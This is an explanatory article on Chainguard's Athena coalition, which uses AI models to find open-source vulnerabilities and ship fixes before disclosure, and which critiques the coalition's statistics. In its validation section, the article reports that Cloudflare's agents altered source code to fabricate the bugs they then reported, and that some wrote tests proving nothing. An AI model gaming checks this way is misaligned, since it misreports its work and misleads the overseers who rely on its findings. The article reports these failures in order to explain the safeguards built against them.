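# Athena, the Chainguard-led coalition to fix open-source vulnerabilities with AI

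## What Athena is and who belongs to it

Athena is an industry coalition for finding and repairing security flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and change. The American company Chainguard launched it on June 15, 2026, and runs it. Members look for flaws with frontier AI models, the most capable models available, and send their results to Chainguard confidentially. Chainguard prepares repairs while the flaws are still secret, and security companies block attacks in the meantime. The coalition then publishes the flaws and their repairs.

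Chainguard (2026) named ten other founding members in the launch release. Two are banks, BNY and JPMorganChase. Cisco makes networking equipment, Cloudflare runs a global network that carries and filters website traffic, and Docker makes tools for packaging and running software. Corridor and DepthFirst are young security companies. Kyndryl, LTM (called by its older name, LTIMindtree, in the first version of the release and much of the press coverage) and PwC run other companies' computer systems or advise on them. Chainguard said Athena had more than two dozen member organisations in total but did not name the rest.

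According to the release, Athena was already in operation and had processed more than 20,000 reports. Three weeks later, in Chainguard's *Summer of Clearinghouses*, chief executive and co-founder Dan Lorenc said the company had quietly built the system some months before, after customers and the people running the frontier model programs asked for it. He said Chainguard went public only because other organisations had begun to announce similar schemes. The evidence for this early activity is the company's own account. Trade publications repeated the figures in June, but Chainguard did not begin to disclose Athena's findings until late September, so for the first three months outsiders had no disclosed findings to check the figures against.

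### A flaw three levels down

Most terms in this field describe where code came from and who knows what about it. For example, Chainguard's *Expanding Athena*, a progress report from July, traces an imaginary bug in a parsing library that sits "three levels down" in other software. That software could belong to a bank.

The bank's programmers have written an application that accepts loan documents from customers. To read the documents, it uses an open-source toolkit, which relies on a smaller package to open files. That package relies in turn on a parsing library, which converts a file's raw bytes into something a program can use. Each piece of outside code that a program needs in order to work is called a dependency. Nobody at the bank chose the parsing library, and quite possibly nobody there has heard of it. But an operating system normally grants permissions to a running program as a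 whole, not to its separate parts. As Lorenc points out, a flaw in the most obscure dependency therefore runs with the same privileges as the application that loaded it. If the loan application can read customer records, so can an attacker who takes over the parsing library.

The parsing library's maintainers, who are often volunteers, look after the project and decide what goes into it. Their original project is "upstream" of everyone who copies, changes or ships the code, and the bank is "downstream". The newest state of the upstream code is its "head". Suppose the maintainers are working on version 4 while the bank still runs version 2. This is common because moving to a new major version often means changing everything that depends on it.

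Now an AI model discovers that a malformed file can make the parser write outside the memory set aside for it. This is a vulnerability, a mistake that an attacker can use to make a program do something it should not. A report of such a flaw is called a "finding", and it may turn out to be a duplicate, a false alarm or a real vulnerability.

The right next step depends mainly on whether the mistake is still present at head. If it is, and the public neither knows about it nor has a fix, the flaw is a zero-day. The established practice for zero-days is coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maintainers privately, and the two sides agree on a date to publish the flaw together with its fix. The period of secrecy until then is called an embargo. It works only if everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet, and disputes over embargoes can be bitter. In October 2026, Gooding (2026) reported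 in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* that Chainguard itself had been accused of breaking one.

When a vulnerability is published, it usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the standard public identifier for a known flaw. Only authorised organisations may assign CVEs, and Chainguard (2026) announced on September 22 that it had become one of them. Most scanners, the tools that companies use to check their software for known vulnerabilities, depend on CVEs, so the bank's scanner will probably miss a flaw that doesn't have one.

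The maintainers may instead have rewritten the file-reading code for version 3, and the mistake disappeared in the process, so the flaw is fixed at head. If nobody published a notice, perhaps because nobody realised the old code was dangerous, the repair is a silent fix. The maintainers have nothing left to fix in their current code, but the bank is still exposed and has no CVE to alert it. Chainguard reported in July that a large share of the vulnerabilities it handles are of this sort.

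An OSV record and a backport can both help the bank. An OSV record is a machine-readable entry that lists exactly which versions of an open-source package a flaw affects. For example, OSV's *CGA-2w9c-phq9-xm8h* (2026), from Chainguard's own feed, lists 0.4.12-r32 as the fixed version of a package named aactl and every earlier version as affected. A scanner can compare such a record with what a company has installed, whether or not a CVE exists. A backport is a fix adapted from one version of a program to an older one, and it would let the bank remove the flaw while staying on version 2. The maintainers are unlikely to supply one because they tell anyone on version 2 to upgrade, which is usually the right advice.

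### What Chainguard sells

Chainguard was already in the business of supplying repaired copies of other people's software. Former Google engineers founded the company in 2021, according to a Contrary Research profile, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it raised $280 million in October 2025. Its best-known products are container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run the same way on any machine. Chainguard rebuilds these images from source code, leaves out parts that most users do not need, and keeps repairing them as new flaws become known. It does the same for Python, Java and JavaScript libraries. In June its catalogue held more than 2,500 images and millions of library versions, according to Chainguard's *Everything we announced during AI Readiness Innovation Week*.

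The same announcement gives an example close to the bank's problem. Spring Boot 2.7, a version of a widely used Java framework, lost support in November 2023. Chainguard counted 143 CVEs without patches across 79 of the projects involved. A company that still depends on that version can live with the flaws, try to fix them itself, make a disruptive upgrade, or buy Chainguard's rebuilt package, which has the fixes backported.

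A staff of ordinary size couldn't do this by hand for thousands of projects, so the company uses an automated build system. When someone publishes a notice about a flaw, the system fetches the affected source code, rebuilds the software, tests it and adds a cryptographic signature that lets customers confirm where the copy came from. Lorenc wrote that Chainguard repairs most CVEs in about two days, nearly always without human involvement, and that it has dealt with well over 100,000 in total. By his account, Athena needed little new machinery, because the build system already used public notices to produce repaired software and the coalition added private ones.

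That is a good reason to think Chainguard can rebuild and deliver software at the necessary scale, but a weaker reason to think the fixes will be right. A public notice normally comes with a fix by the maintainers, which Chainguard can adopt or backport, so somebody who knows the code has already decided what a correct repair looks like. A zero-day has no such fix. Chainguard's *This Shit is Hard*, an engineering post from August, treats writing an original fix as a separate job, much harder than adopting or backporting one, because the burden of proof falls entirely on the company.

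Athena has many members, but Chainguard owns its central infrastructure. The coalition is also tied to Chainguard's commercial products. Members receive early repaired versions through Chainguard Libraries, and every customer of that service receives the patches on the day of disclosure.

### What the members do

Chainguard's website for Athena, *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks*, divides the other members into four roles. Submitters contribute findings that are not yet public. Platforms, such as companies that operate large networks, stop attacks with rules on traffic, networks and individual devices. Cybersecurity vendors add their own means of detecting and blocking attacks. Professional services firms help submitters install fixes across large organisations before disclosure. In its July release, Chainguard (2026) described its security partners as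 the largest group in the coalition, which would suggest that more members defend against flaws than report them.

Organisations apply to join, and Chainguard vets them before admitting them. Submitters can keep a finding private, share it with a chosen part of the coalition or open it to all members. Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches* adds that each submitter also sets the embargo timetable.

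The founding members' initial commitments seem to have varied. Cloudflare's head of threat intelligence said in the launch release that the company was already using its network to block attacks on flaws before they were made public. BNY's chief information security officer said only that Athena "may help us" to address risks earlier. Docker has a catalogue of more than 3,500 hardened images, with a free and open-source community edition, which offers an alternative to Chainguard's best-known product. In its statement on joining, Docker (2026) argued that no single vendor sees the whole picture and that companies had limited the damage from earlier attacks in 2026 by sharing information while the attacks were happening. The only contributions to Athena it named were its expertise and its reach among developers.

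AI enters this arrangement at two separate points, which short accounts of the coalition tend to conflate. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026), for instance, describes the coalition as a whole using AI to address vulnerabilities. In practice, the members' models find them. Many submitters have access to restricted programs such as OpenAI's Daybreak or Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Anthropic's Mythos model for defensive work. According to Lorenc, the most productive way for a company to use such a model is to give it a running application in an isolated environment, along with the source code and a debugger (a tool for inspecting a program as it runs), and tell it to break the application. The company wrote only a small part of that application. The rest is open source, and the attack that the model devises may depend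 on a library three levels down. The company can repair its own code at once, but it has no authority over the library, so it sends this kind of finding to Athena.

Chainguard's own AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, write and test each fix. An automated review then looks for faults in the fix, and the system refers any question it cannot settle to a person. The division of labour has become a little less clear since the launch. In a September post, also published by The Hacker News as *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), Lorenc said that Chainguard had joined Project Glasswing and was now finding vulnerabilities itself.

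### From finding to disclosure

Chainguard divides the process into five stages: find, fix, shield, surface and disclose. Suppose the flaw is in the bank's parsing library. In the first stage, a member submits it through an encrypted portal, and Chainguard merges it with any duplicates, traces when it entered the code and checks whether it is still present at head. Chainguard calls this part of Athena, which pools and sorts reports from many sources, a clearinghouse. In the second stage, the company builds a repaired version under embargo, which members can use for 30 days before disclosure. In the third, platforms and security vendors add non-patch mitigations, which block an attack without changing the vulnerable code. One example is a traffic rule that stops the malformed file before it reaches the bank. In the fourth, Chainguard issues an OSV record, which security partners use to tell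 customers which of their systems still run an affected version. In the fifth, the flaw and its fix become public. If the flaw exists at head, the fix goes to the maintainers through Akrites, a Linux Foundation initiative for that purpose. If only old versions are vulnerable, Chainguard handles the disclosure and publishes the patch files.

The outline has changed somewhat since the launch. In June, Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats* reported Lorenc's account of the scheme, which also had five steps, but two were for blocking attacks and none was for telling users about old versions. By July, blocking was a single step and "surface" had been added. The reason is probably the number of silent fixes among the early findings, for which warning users matters at least as much as a secret patch.

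Membership is harder to follow than the process. Chainguard claimed more than two dozen members in June, announced eight more in July, and in November still gave the figure as more than two dozen. Some of the July arrivals may have belonged to the coalition from the start without being named, or some members may prefer to stay anonymous. The main public events up to November were these:

- June 15, 2026: Chainguard launched Athena with ten named partners.
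- July 7, 2026: Akamai, Black Duck, Cycode, JFrog, Morgan Stanley, Qualys, Upwind and Zafran joined, and Chainguard announced that it would hand finished fixes to Akrites.
- September 28, 2026: Athena's disclosures began, about two months later than the launch release had promised, with a planned first batch of about 50 silent fixes.
- November 2026: Athena's website showed 28 named members, including Chainguard and newer arrivals such as Palo Alto Networks, Sysdig and HCLTech. PwC, a founding member that Chainguard had still listed in July, was not among the names.

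## The argument for fixing flaws before they are made public

Athena's members get a fix, or some other protection, before a flaw becomes public. Chainguard's case for this head start, made mostly in *Summer of Clearinghouses*, comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI models find real flaws faster than maintainers can repair them.
2. Attackers often exploit a flaw before the public knows about it.
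3. Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw is.
4. Protection must therefore be in place before disclosure.

There is something to all three premises, but Chainguard overstates how often attackers strike first, and the conclusion leaves open who gets the protection.

### More findings than repairs

Much of the evidence comes from two programs that give defenders powerful models. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 organisations, because it considered its Mythos model too open to misuse for general release. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 more organisations in June. Its May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says the first partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software in about a month. Mozilla, for instance, found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150,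 more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also ran Mythos on more than 1,000 open-source projects.

OpenAI launched its counterpart, a family of products called Daybreak, on May 11, as Jungco (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*. One of them, Codex Security, scans a company's code, checks whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw and drafts a patch. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, only to defenders it had vetted. In *Daybreak* (2026), an update from June, OpenAI wrote that the bottleneck had shifted from finding vulnerabilities to patching them.

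Both companies sell the models that do the finding, so they have an interest in large numbers. But Anthropic (2026) also publishes a dashboard that counts its open-source findings at each stage, including the stages where they pile up. On November 2, 2026, it showed the following:

| Stage | Findings | What Anthropic counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Suspected flaws from its models, before any human check |
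| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms had tried to reproduce and assess |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged to be real (94.2%) |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Confirmed flaws that had gone to maintainers with a written report |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Findings sent to maintainers without the independent check |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which maintainers had responded |
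| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers had released a fix |

The two kinds of report add up to 5,087, so maintainers had patched about 12% of what Anthropic sent them.

The 94.2% is good evidence that the models find real bugs, but a bug counts as confirmed even if somebody had already reported it, or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because attackers can't normally reach the code. Anthropic also prioritizes the candidates that look most serious, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 that the firms have not reviewed. Severity is harder to judge than validity. The firms agreed with 88% of Claude's severity ratings overall, but with only 170 of its 302 critical ratings. An overworked maintainer who starts with the critical reports will therefore spend some time on less serious flaws.

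Findings are waiting in three queues. The longest holds roughly 28,000 candidates that nobody has reviewed or sent on. About 4,100 more have passed review but have not gone to maintainers. Some of these are duplicates, but Anthropic says it is holding back many confirmed bugs for lack of capacity. The third queue holds the 4,458 reports with no known fix. Maintainers have seen only about 13% of what the models produced, and Anthropic says its own human review limits the rate, so the maintainers are not to blame for the whole delay. But clearing the first two queues would only lengthen the third. Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

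The 12% has innocent explanations too. Some reports are recent, some of the unreviewed ones are false alarms, and some maintainers fix a bug without announcing it, which leaves Anthropic to notice the fix. In May, Anthropic first explained that it was still early in the usual 90-day disclosure window. That explanation can now be checked against earlier totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, listed 1,596 reports and 97 patches as of May 22, or about 6% patched. The share patched has since doubled, but the number of reports without a known fix has tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic sent about 150 reports a week, and the count of patches rose by about 23 a week.

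More time has led to more fixes, but not nearly enough. Even if all 629 patches went to flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, 967 of those early reports would still have had no known fix more than five months later. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the early reports without review, and many of those may be minor or wrong. But false alarms alone could explain the missing fixes only if they were far more common among those unreviewed reports than among the findings that outside firms have checked.

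In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the whole exercise. He found it odd that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The dashboard now meets part of this objection. For each finding Anthropic has reported or plans to report, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint that anyone can check the details against when they come out. It also names the affected project and the type of bug once the disclosure window closes. Outsiders still cannot tell from the dashboard why so many reports have no fix.

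The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts a large part of internet traffic, said the security reports and enquiries it receives had risen from about nine a month to roughly 70, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). In March the bug-reporting platform HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people for finding flaws in open-source software, because flaws were being found faster than maintainers could deal with them, according to The Hacker News (2026).

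The best-known case, curl, is weaker evidence than it looks. Daniel Stenberg, who leads work on this widely used data-transfer tool, ended its paid bug bounty in January 2026, before Glasswing existed, complaining of worthless AI-written reports. He has since come to value AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because many people were running the same tools and reporting the same flaws. Junk and duplicate reports take up the time of the few people who fix real flaws, but they don't show that real flaws are being found faster than they can be fixed. OpenAI cites a study by the Linux Foundation and Harvard in which 94% of the widely used projects examined had fewer than ten developers writing over 90% of the code added in a year.

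Flaws get fixed much faster when the people who find them own the code. Companies used Anthropic's Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies repairing their own software. Open source is short of people who understand a project and have the authority to accept a change to it. So the first premise holds, but it supports giving maintainers more help as much as it supports working around them.

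### Attacks that come before the patch

Chainguard supports its claim about early attacks by citing a mean time to exploit of negative seven days, which means that attacks now begin a week before the patch on average. It also says that attackers hit 42% of exploited vulnerabilities before disclosure.

The estimate of negative seven days comes from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It appears in a passage about espionage groups that break into routers and other equipment at the edge of a network. *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (Help Net Security) reports that the mean was 63 days in 2018 and negative one in 2024.

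Analysts calculate such a figure by counting the days from the patch to the first known attack for each flaw known to have been exploited, then averaging the results. The count is negative if the attack came first. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year. In eight cases, the first attack comes five days after the patch. In the other two, spies first use the flaw 55 days before the patch. The total is (8 × 5) − (2 × 55) = −70 days, so the mean is −7 days, even though the patch came first in eight of the ten cases and the median is five days after the patch.

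Mandiant's real data are less lopsided than this. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that Mandiant analyzed 138 exploited flaws from 2023 and found that attackers had used 97 of them, or 70%, before a patch existed.

But the mean leaves out most flaws, because a flaw without an attack has no date to count from. If researchers found another thousand flaws that nobody attacked, the mean in the example would still be −7. Rapid7, a security company, puts confirmed exploitation at about 0.8% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, up sharply from under 0.1% in 2022. At the 2025 rate, the ten exploited flaws in the example would come with some 1,240 others that nobody was known to have used. An available exploit does not mean that an attack will follow, either. Mandiant knew of no attacks on 72% of the 2023 flaws with published exploit code.

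The 42% figure is a mistake that seems to have started with CrowdStrike itself. In its February 24 press release, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote that 42% of vulnerabilities "were exploited before public disclosure". The full report, CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), and its executive summary instead give a 42% year-over-year *increase* in the number of zero-days exploited before disclosure. That increase does not tell us what share of vulnerabilities were exploited before disclosure, because a rise from 50 zero-days to 71 is 42% whether attackers used 100 flaws that year or 1,000.

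Sources differ even on whether there was an increase. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They saw a trend towards stable numbers.

Of the 90 flaws in their count, 39 were in operating systems and 21 in security and networking products, and large technology companies were the vendors most often affected. The three flaws that attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were in server products from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Commercial products contain plenty of open-source code, so these figures don't rule out open-source code as a source of the flaws. Still, they are poor evidence about obscure dependencies like the bank's parsing library.

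These figures are also from 2025, when attackers did not have models like Mythos. Kutscher wrote that breaches that year were not the direct result of AI. If attackers get comparable models, small libraries could become much more attractive targets, since searching them will take very little effort. This forecast is reasonable and probably the best support for Chainguard's second premise, but the statistics Chainguard cites do not establish it.

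### What a published fix gives away

Fixes to open-source software are public, so anyone can compare the code before and after and see which lines changed. If the new version checks the length of a file header and the old one didn't, an attacker knows what to try on everyone who hasn't updated. Browser makers have worried for years about attackers who use the time between a fix appearing in the public code and reaching people's computers. The skill and patience needed to read such changes used to protect users.

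Chainguard says that in its own experiments it turned an advisory, the public notice of a flaw, into a working exploit in under an hour, with no published attack code to copy from. This is weak evidence because the company did not say how many advisories it tried, how serious the flaws were or how often the attempt failed. It shows that an hour can be enough, but not how typical that is.

Two cases from July 2026, both described by the security training company PentesterLab (2026), are more persuasive because they happened outside a vendor's laboratory. Researchers announced that they had found a serious flaw in Fastjson, a Java library for handling data, but withheld the technical details. Other people started looking for it, and working exploits appeared before the full account did. Much the same happened with WordPress, the website software, where outsiders reconstructed a flaw and built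 exploits before its discoverers had published their research. The Fastjson case shows that the danger begins before the advisory, with any public hint that a flaw exists.

Some maintainers used to hide a security fix among renamed variables and reformatted code, expecting that few attackers would read thousands of changed lines to find it. Louis Nyffenegger, PentesterLab's founder, says this defence is failing because a language model will read them all. He thinks AI still favours defenders on balance, because maintainers can use it to review code and ship fixes faster, but that the time attackers need to work out a flaw from its fix is shrinking quickly.

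Real attacks seem to be speeding up as well. CrowdStrike (2026) looked at flaws with public demonstration code and found that 88% of the exploitation it observed from January to June 2026 took place within 48 hours of the code's release. The figure again leaves out flaws that nobody attacked. For 2023, Mandiant found no consistent link between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks. AI may have changed that, or the two companies may be seeing different attackers.

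On the whole, this premise is the best supported of the three. Chainguard talks about disclosure day, but the premise also applies to silent fixes. These are in the public code too, so anyone with a model can look for the bank's flaw in the changes that led to version 3 of the parsing library.

### Who gets protected first

Chainguard concludes that the success of a disclosure depends on how much of the world is already protected when it happens. Its example is Log4j, a Java logging library with a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A patch existed early on, but by Chainguard's account a hundred thousand security teams still had to do the same emergency work by hand, searching for the library and writing the same blocking rules, then start again when the first patch turned out to be incomplete. If the rules and rebuilt packages had been ready beforehand, most of that work would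 have been unnecessary.

This is convincing for the organisations that get early protection, but Chainguard concedes that it can include only those it can vet and hold to an embargo. If 1,000 organisations use the parsing library and 50 are protected in advance, then on disclosure day the other 950 still face an exploit that may be hours away, as they would without Athena, although they may get finished patches and blocking rules sooner. But if the embargo lasts an extra month so that the 50 can prepare, the 950 spend that month unknowingly exposed to anyone who learns of the flaw through a leak or finds it independently.

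Two of the premises are also in tension. If attackers are already using a flaw, secrecy mostly keeps defenders from learning about it, and a prompt public warning may do more good than an embargo. If attackers don't know about the flaw, publication creates the danger, so preparing in secret makes sense. The case for an embargo is therefore strongest for flaws that nobody is attacking, which are nearly all flaws, according to Rapid7's figures. Chainguard's argument would be stronger if it left out the figure of negative seven days.

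### Helping the maintainers instead

If maintainers are short of time, another option is to give them more help. Patch the Planet, which OpenAI and the security research company Trail of Bits announced in June, is an attempt to do this. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), work on each project begins with a conversation with the maintainers about what they need. Engineers then search the code with OpenAI's models, reproduce each finding by hand, discard duplicates and false alarms, correct the severity and write a patch with tests. The maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the flaws.

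Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports the results of the first week, when its engineers worked on 19 projects, including curl, Python and Go. They proposed 64 changes, of which maintainers accepted 37, and filed 51 public issues, of which 19 were already closed with a fix. Comparing 37 out of 64 with Anthropic's 12% would be unfair because many of the accepted changes were tests, build tools or ordinary features, the projects had chosen to take part, and the public totals leave out findings still under embargo.

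The result from aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic, was more telling. After Trail of Bits privately reported a cluster of flaws, the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours. Repairs can be very quick when the report is accurate and a maintainer is available to read it.

The engineers also found that maintainers are hard to replace. Removing duplicates was easy to automate, but identifying false alarms and judging severity were not, because the models tended to rate everything critical. The most helpful aid was a project's own documentation of which attacks it does and does not try to prevent, which sharply cut false alarms in pyca, a Python cryptography project. An outside company that repairs code without this knowledge starts at a disadvantage.

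The difficulty is scale. Anthropic had sent reports to 680 projects by November. By early October, OpenAI's *Daybreak* page listed 41 projects, 858 issues, 263 finished patches and 143 that maintainers had accepted. Even with expert engineers doing most of the work, only about one in six of those issues had led to an accepted patch, although some will have turned out not to need one. OpenAI put its total commitment to open-source security at $17 million in credits and direct support, some of which goes to other groups.

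Helping maintainers directly still looks like the better first choice for a flaw in the latest code of an actively maintained project. The fix goes into the original code, where everyone can get it without joining a coalition, and Chainguard itself values a fix accepted upstream more than one that reaches only its own customers. But attackers can learn about the flaw from the fix as soon as it is public, and users still have to install it. The fix also doesn't help the bank that cannot leave version 2, and a library abandoned years ago has no maintainers for Trail of Bits to contact.

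## How findings are collected, sorted and counted

Many of the flaws that reach Athena affect only old releases, like the bank's version 2 of the parsing library. This is because members often test applications they run themselves, so their models find flaws in whichever versions of the imported libraries are installed. In Chainguard's *Summer of Clearinghouses*, Lorenc called the many open-source findings a by-product, since nobody had set out to search those libraries.

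Lorenc pointed out in his September post in The Hacker News that most of the software people run is old. A search that starts with the open-source project would probably find a different mix of flaws, because engineers who work with a project's maintainers, such as those at Trail of Bits, mostly look at code still under development. The flaws they find are therefore more likely to be present at head.

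Chainguard now runs its own searches through Project Glasswing. The Hacker News reports that a six-hour run with Mythos on one project found more than a dozen flaws that Athena validated. Most would let an attacker run code on a machine without logging in, which is about as serious as a flaw can be. One run on one project is weak evidence of what an average run would find, and Chainguard had good reason to publicise a productive one. But this one suggests how fast a single team with a strong model can create work for everybody else. Because Chainguard runs its own searches, it now finds some of the flaws that it also validates, fixes and counts, whereas Anthropic has outside firms check many of its findings.

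### From the portal to the feed

According to Chainguard, members who use the encrypted portal can submit findings anonymously and choose who sees them and how long the embargo lasts. These controls matter because a finding could reveal a good deal about a member's own systems, for example if it includes a working attack that a model built on a bank's loan application. The bank will want to remove those details, but Chainguard needs enough of them to reproduce the flaw.

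Someone then has to confirm that the flaw is real, which can take a lot of work. Cloudflare, a founding member of Athena, searches its code with its own system of AI agents. Its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how the agents sometimes altered the source code to make an attack work, then reported the bug they had created. Other agents wrote tests that proved nothing, such as one showing that a command for running programs runs programs.

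Cloudflare requires an agent to state who the attacker is and which security boundary the flaw crosses before it can file a finding. The agent must also supply a test that triggers the flaw in the unmodified code. If it can't, Cloudflare treats the finding as fake. Conventional software checks that the files named in the report exist, and a separate agent, which cannot file findings of its own, tries to disprove the claim. Findings that pass these checks go to a second system that runs on a different model, because two different models are less likely to make the same mistake.

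Chainguard says its members' submissions are already vetted, so much of this checking should happen before a finding reaches the portal. But it evidently doesn't catch everything. The episode notes for Chain of Thought's interview with Lorenc, *Time to Exploit is Negative*, list validation and removing duplicates among the reasons 40,000 findings don't amount to 40,000 CVEs.

Two reports are duplicates if a single repair would resolve both, but duplicates can be hard to recognise. Suppose two members report the flaw in the parsing library. One runs version 2.1 and triggered it with a loan document, while the other runs version 2.6 and triggered it with an insurance form. The line numbers differ, the files may have different names, and the two models' descriptions of the problem are worded differently.

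An AI model can often tell whether two findings describe the same flaw, but it can't compare every pair, because 40,000 findings make about 800 million pairs. Cloudflare uses conventional software to index its findings by the files, functions, security boundaries and unusual words they mention. The index produces a short list of likely matches for each new finding, which an AI agent then checks for a shared cause. If Athena merges two separate flaws, one may stay in the code after the other is fixed. If it fails to merge two reports of the same flaw, it counts the flaw twice and people waste time on the second report.

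Chainguard next traces when the mistake entered the code and looks for the same pattern elsewhere. If the parsing flaw arrived in version 1.4 and disappeared in version 3.0, the bank on version 2 needs a fix but a company on version 1.2 doesn't. One way to find where the flaw began is to run the test that triggers it on progressively older releases until the test no longer triggers it, although a test can also fail on an old release for an unrelated reason.

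The tracing also makes OSV records more precise, because they have a field for the version that introduced a flaw. In OSV's *CGA-w9w3-8pqx-4php* (2026), a public Chainguard record from outside Athena, that field is zero, so scanners treat every version before the fix as affected. That is the cautious choice when nobody knows which version introduced the flaw, but it can raise false alarms for companies running a version that predates it.

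Chainguard also checks whether the flaw is still present in the latest upstream code, but this can change during an embargo. Maintainers may rewrite the vulnerable code for unrelated reasons, without knowing that anyone has reported the flaw. According to Help Net Security, Athena therefore keeps comparing its findings with upstream activity.

The results go into a private OSV feed. Chainguard's *Athena*, the coalition's website, says that submitting members also receive anonymized intelligence drawn from all submissions. A bank might learn from it that a library it uses has a growing number of flaws, without learning who reported them. Security partners get more detail because they have to write rules that block attacks. Removing names may not always protect a submitter, because in a coalition of a few dozen organisations, a report about an unusual library could reveal which member runs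 it.

### What the totals count

Chainguard's public figures mix four different units:

- A finding is one report of a suspected flaw.
- A validated vulnerability is a flaw that somebody has confirmed to be real, counted once however many people reported it.
- A patch is a change to the code that repairs one or more vulnerabilities.
- An affected project is an open-source project with at least one vulnerability in its code.

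The numbers of findings, validated vulnerabilities, affected projects and patches can't be calculated from one another. Suppose five members report the flaw in the parsing library and a sixth sends a false alarm about the same library. Athena has six findings, one validated vulnerability and one affected project. If Chainguard writes separate backports for versions 1 and 2, it may count two patches for one vulnerability. If it then fixes ten smaller flaws in the library together, it may count one patch for ten vulnerabilities.

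Chainguard has published these totals:

| Date in 2026 | Findings | Patches | Projects | Validated zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 15 | More than 20,000 | More than 2,000 | 500 | Not given |
| July 5 | More than 20,000 | More than 2,000 | 500 | Not given |
| July 7 | More than 40,000 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| September 15 | More than 40,000 | More than 2,000 | More than 500 | Not given |
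| Late November | Not given | Not given | Not given | 21,175 |

The June figures work out to ten findings per patch, but Chainguard may not have fixed exactly a tenth of the flaws, since some findings were presumably duplicates or false alarms and some patches may have repaired several flaws. It is also unclear whether the patches were ready to install. In the launch release, Chainguard (2026) wrote in one place that it had "shipped" them and in another that it had "generated" them, which can happen long before anyone can install them.

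The findings total is also unclear. Chainguard's July press release refers to 40,000 "findings" in its subheading but "vulnerabilities" in its text. Lorenc's September post lists the same number among Athena's intake figures, which suggests that it covers everything members sent in, confirmed or not, so "findings" is the safer word.

How fast the findings arrived is also unclear. Chainguard's July announcement gives 40,000 as the total to date. Half of those had arrived by the launch, so about 20,000 were added over the next three weeks. Chain of Thought reports that Athena processed more than 40,000 findings in a single month, which conflicts with the announcement. Lorenc was still using the June total on July 5, but he was probably repeating an old number, since Chainguard announced two days later that the total had doubled.

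The number of findings depends on how hard people look as well as on how many flaws there are, so a doubling doesn't mean the code is twice as bad as thought. New members had joined the coalition, and Cloudflare found that one run of its original search tool caught only about half the bugs that repeated runs did. Cloudflare was still finding new bugs when it searched the same code again.

The September figures pair July's count of findings with June's count of patches. Chainguard probably updated only the findings count, since otherwise Athena would have taken in another 20,000 findings without producing many more patches or finding flaws in many more projects. Still, a current patch count would have been the obvious way to support Lorenc's claim, in the same post, that generating fixes had never been the bottleneck.

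The July announcement also gives two different figures for the share of flaws in packages more than five years old. Chainguard first wrote that it was about 7%, then referred to "that 11%-over-five-years-old number". With 40,000 findings, the difference is about 1,600. The press release gives only the 7% figure, so Chainguard probably meant to publish that one.

Neither percentage is good evidence for Chainguard's claim that these flaws survived years of expert review. A ten-year-old library can contain a flaw that was added recently. And if "packages" refers to old releases, the maintainers may have removed the flaw from newer ones years ago. The age of each flaw would show whether the claim is true, and Chainguard should have that information because it traces when each flaw entered the code.

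The newest figure is the 21,175 "validated zero days" that Chainguard showed on Athena's website in late November. It could be the number of distinct, confirmed flaws left after Athena had checked and merged its findings. If so, and if the findings total was still at least 40,000, no more than 53% of the findings had become separate validated flaws. Some of the rest would be duplicates and some might still be waiting for a check, so they would not all be wrong. But 21,175 is also close to the June total for findings, so it may be an older count under a new name, although Chainguard had kept the rest of the page up to date.

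The term "zero days" is also ambiguous, because many of the flaws Chainguard handles are already fixed in the latest source code. Either the count of 21,175 excludes those flaws, or Chainguard calls any flaw without a public notice a zero day. If it does the latter, the total includes flaws whose fixes have been in public code for years.

Chainguard could clear this up by publishing a stage-by-stage breakdown like Anthropic's, which would not reveal any undisclosed flaws. Lorenc seems to accept the principle. In July he wrote that "findings are vanity" and told customers to distrust any clearinghouse that cites the size of its pool when asked about its performance.

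### Severity and reach

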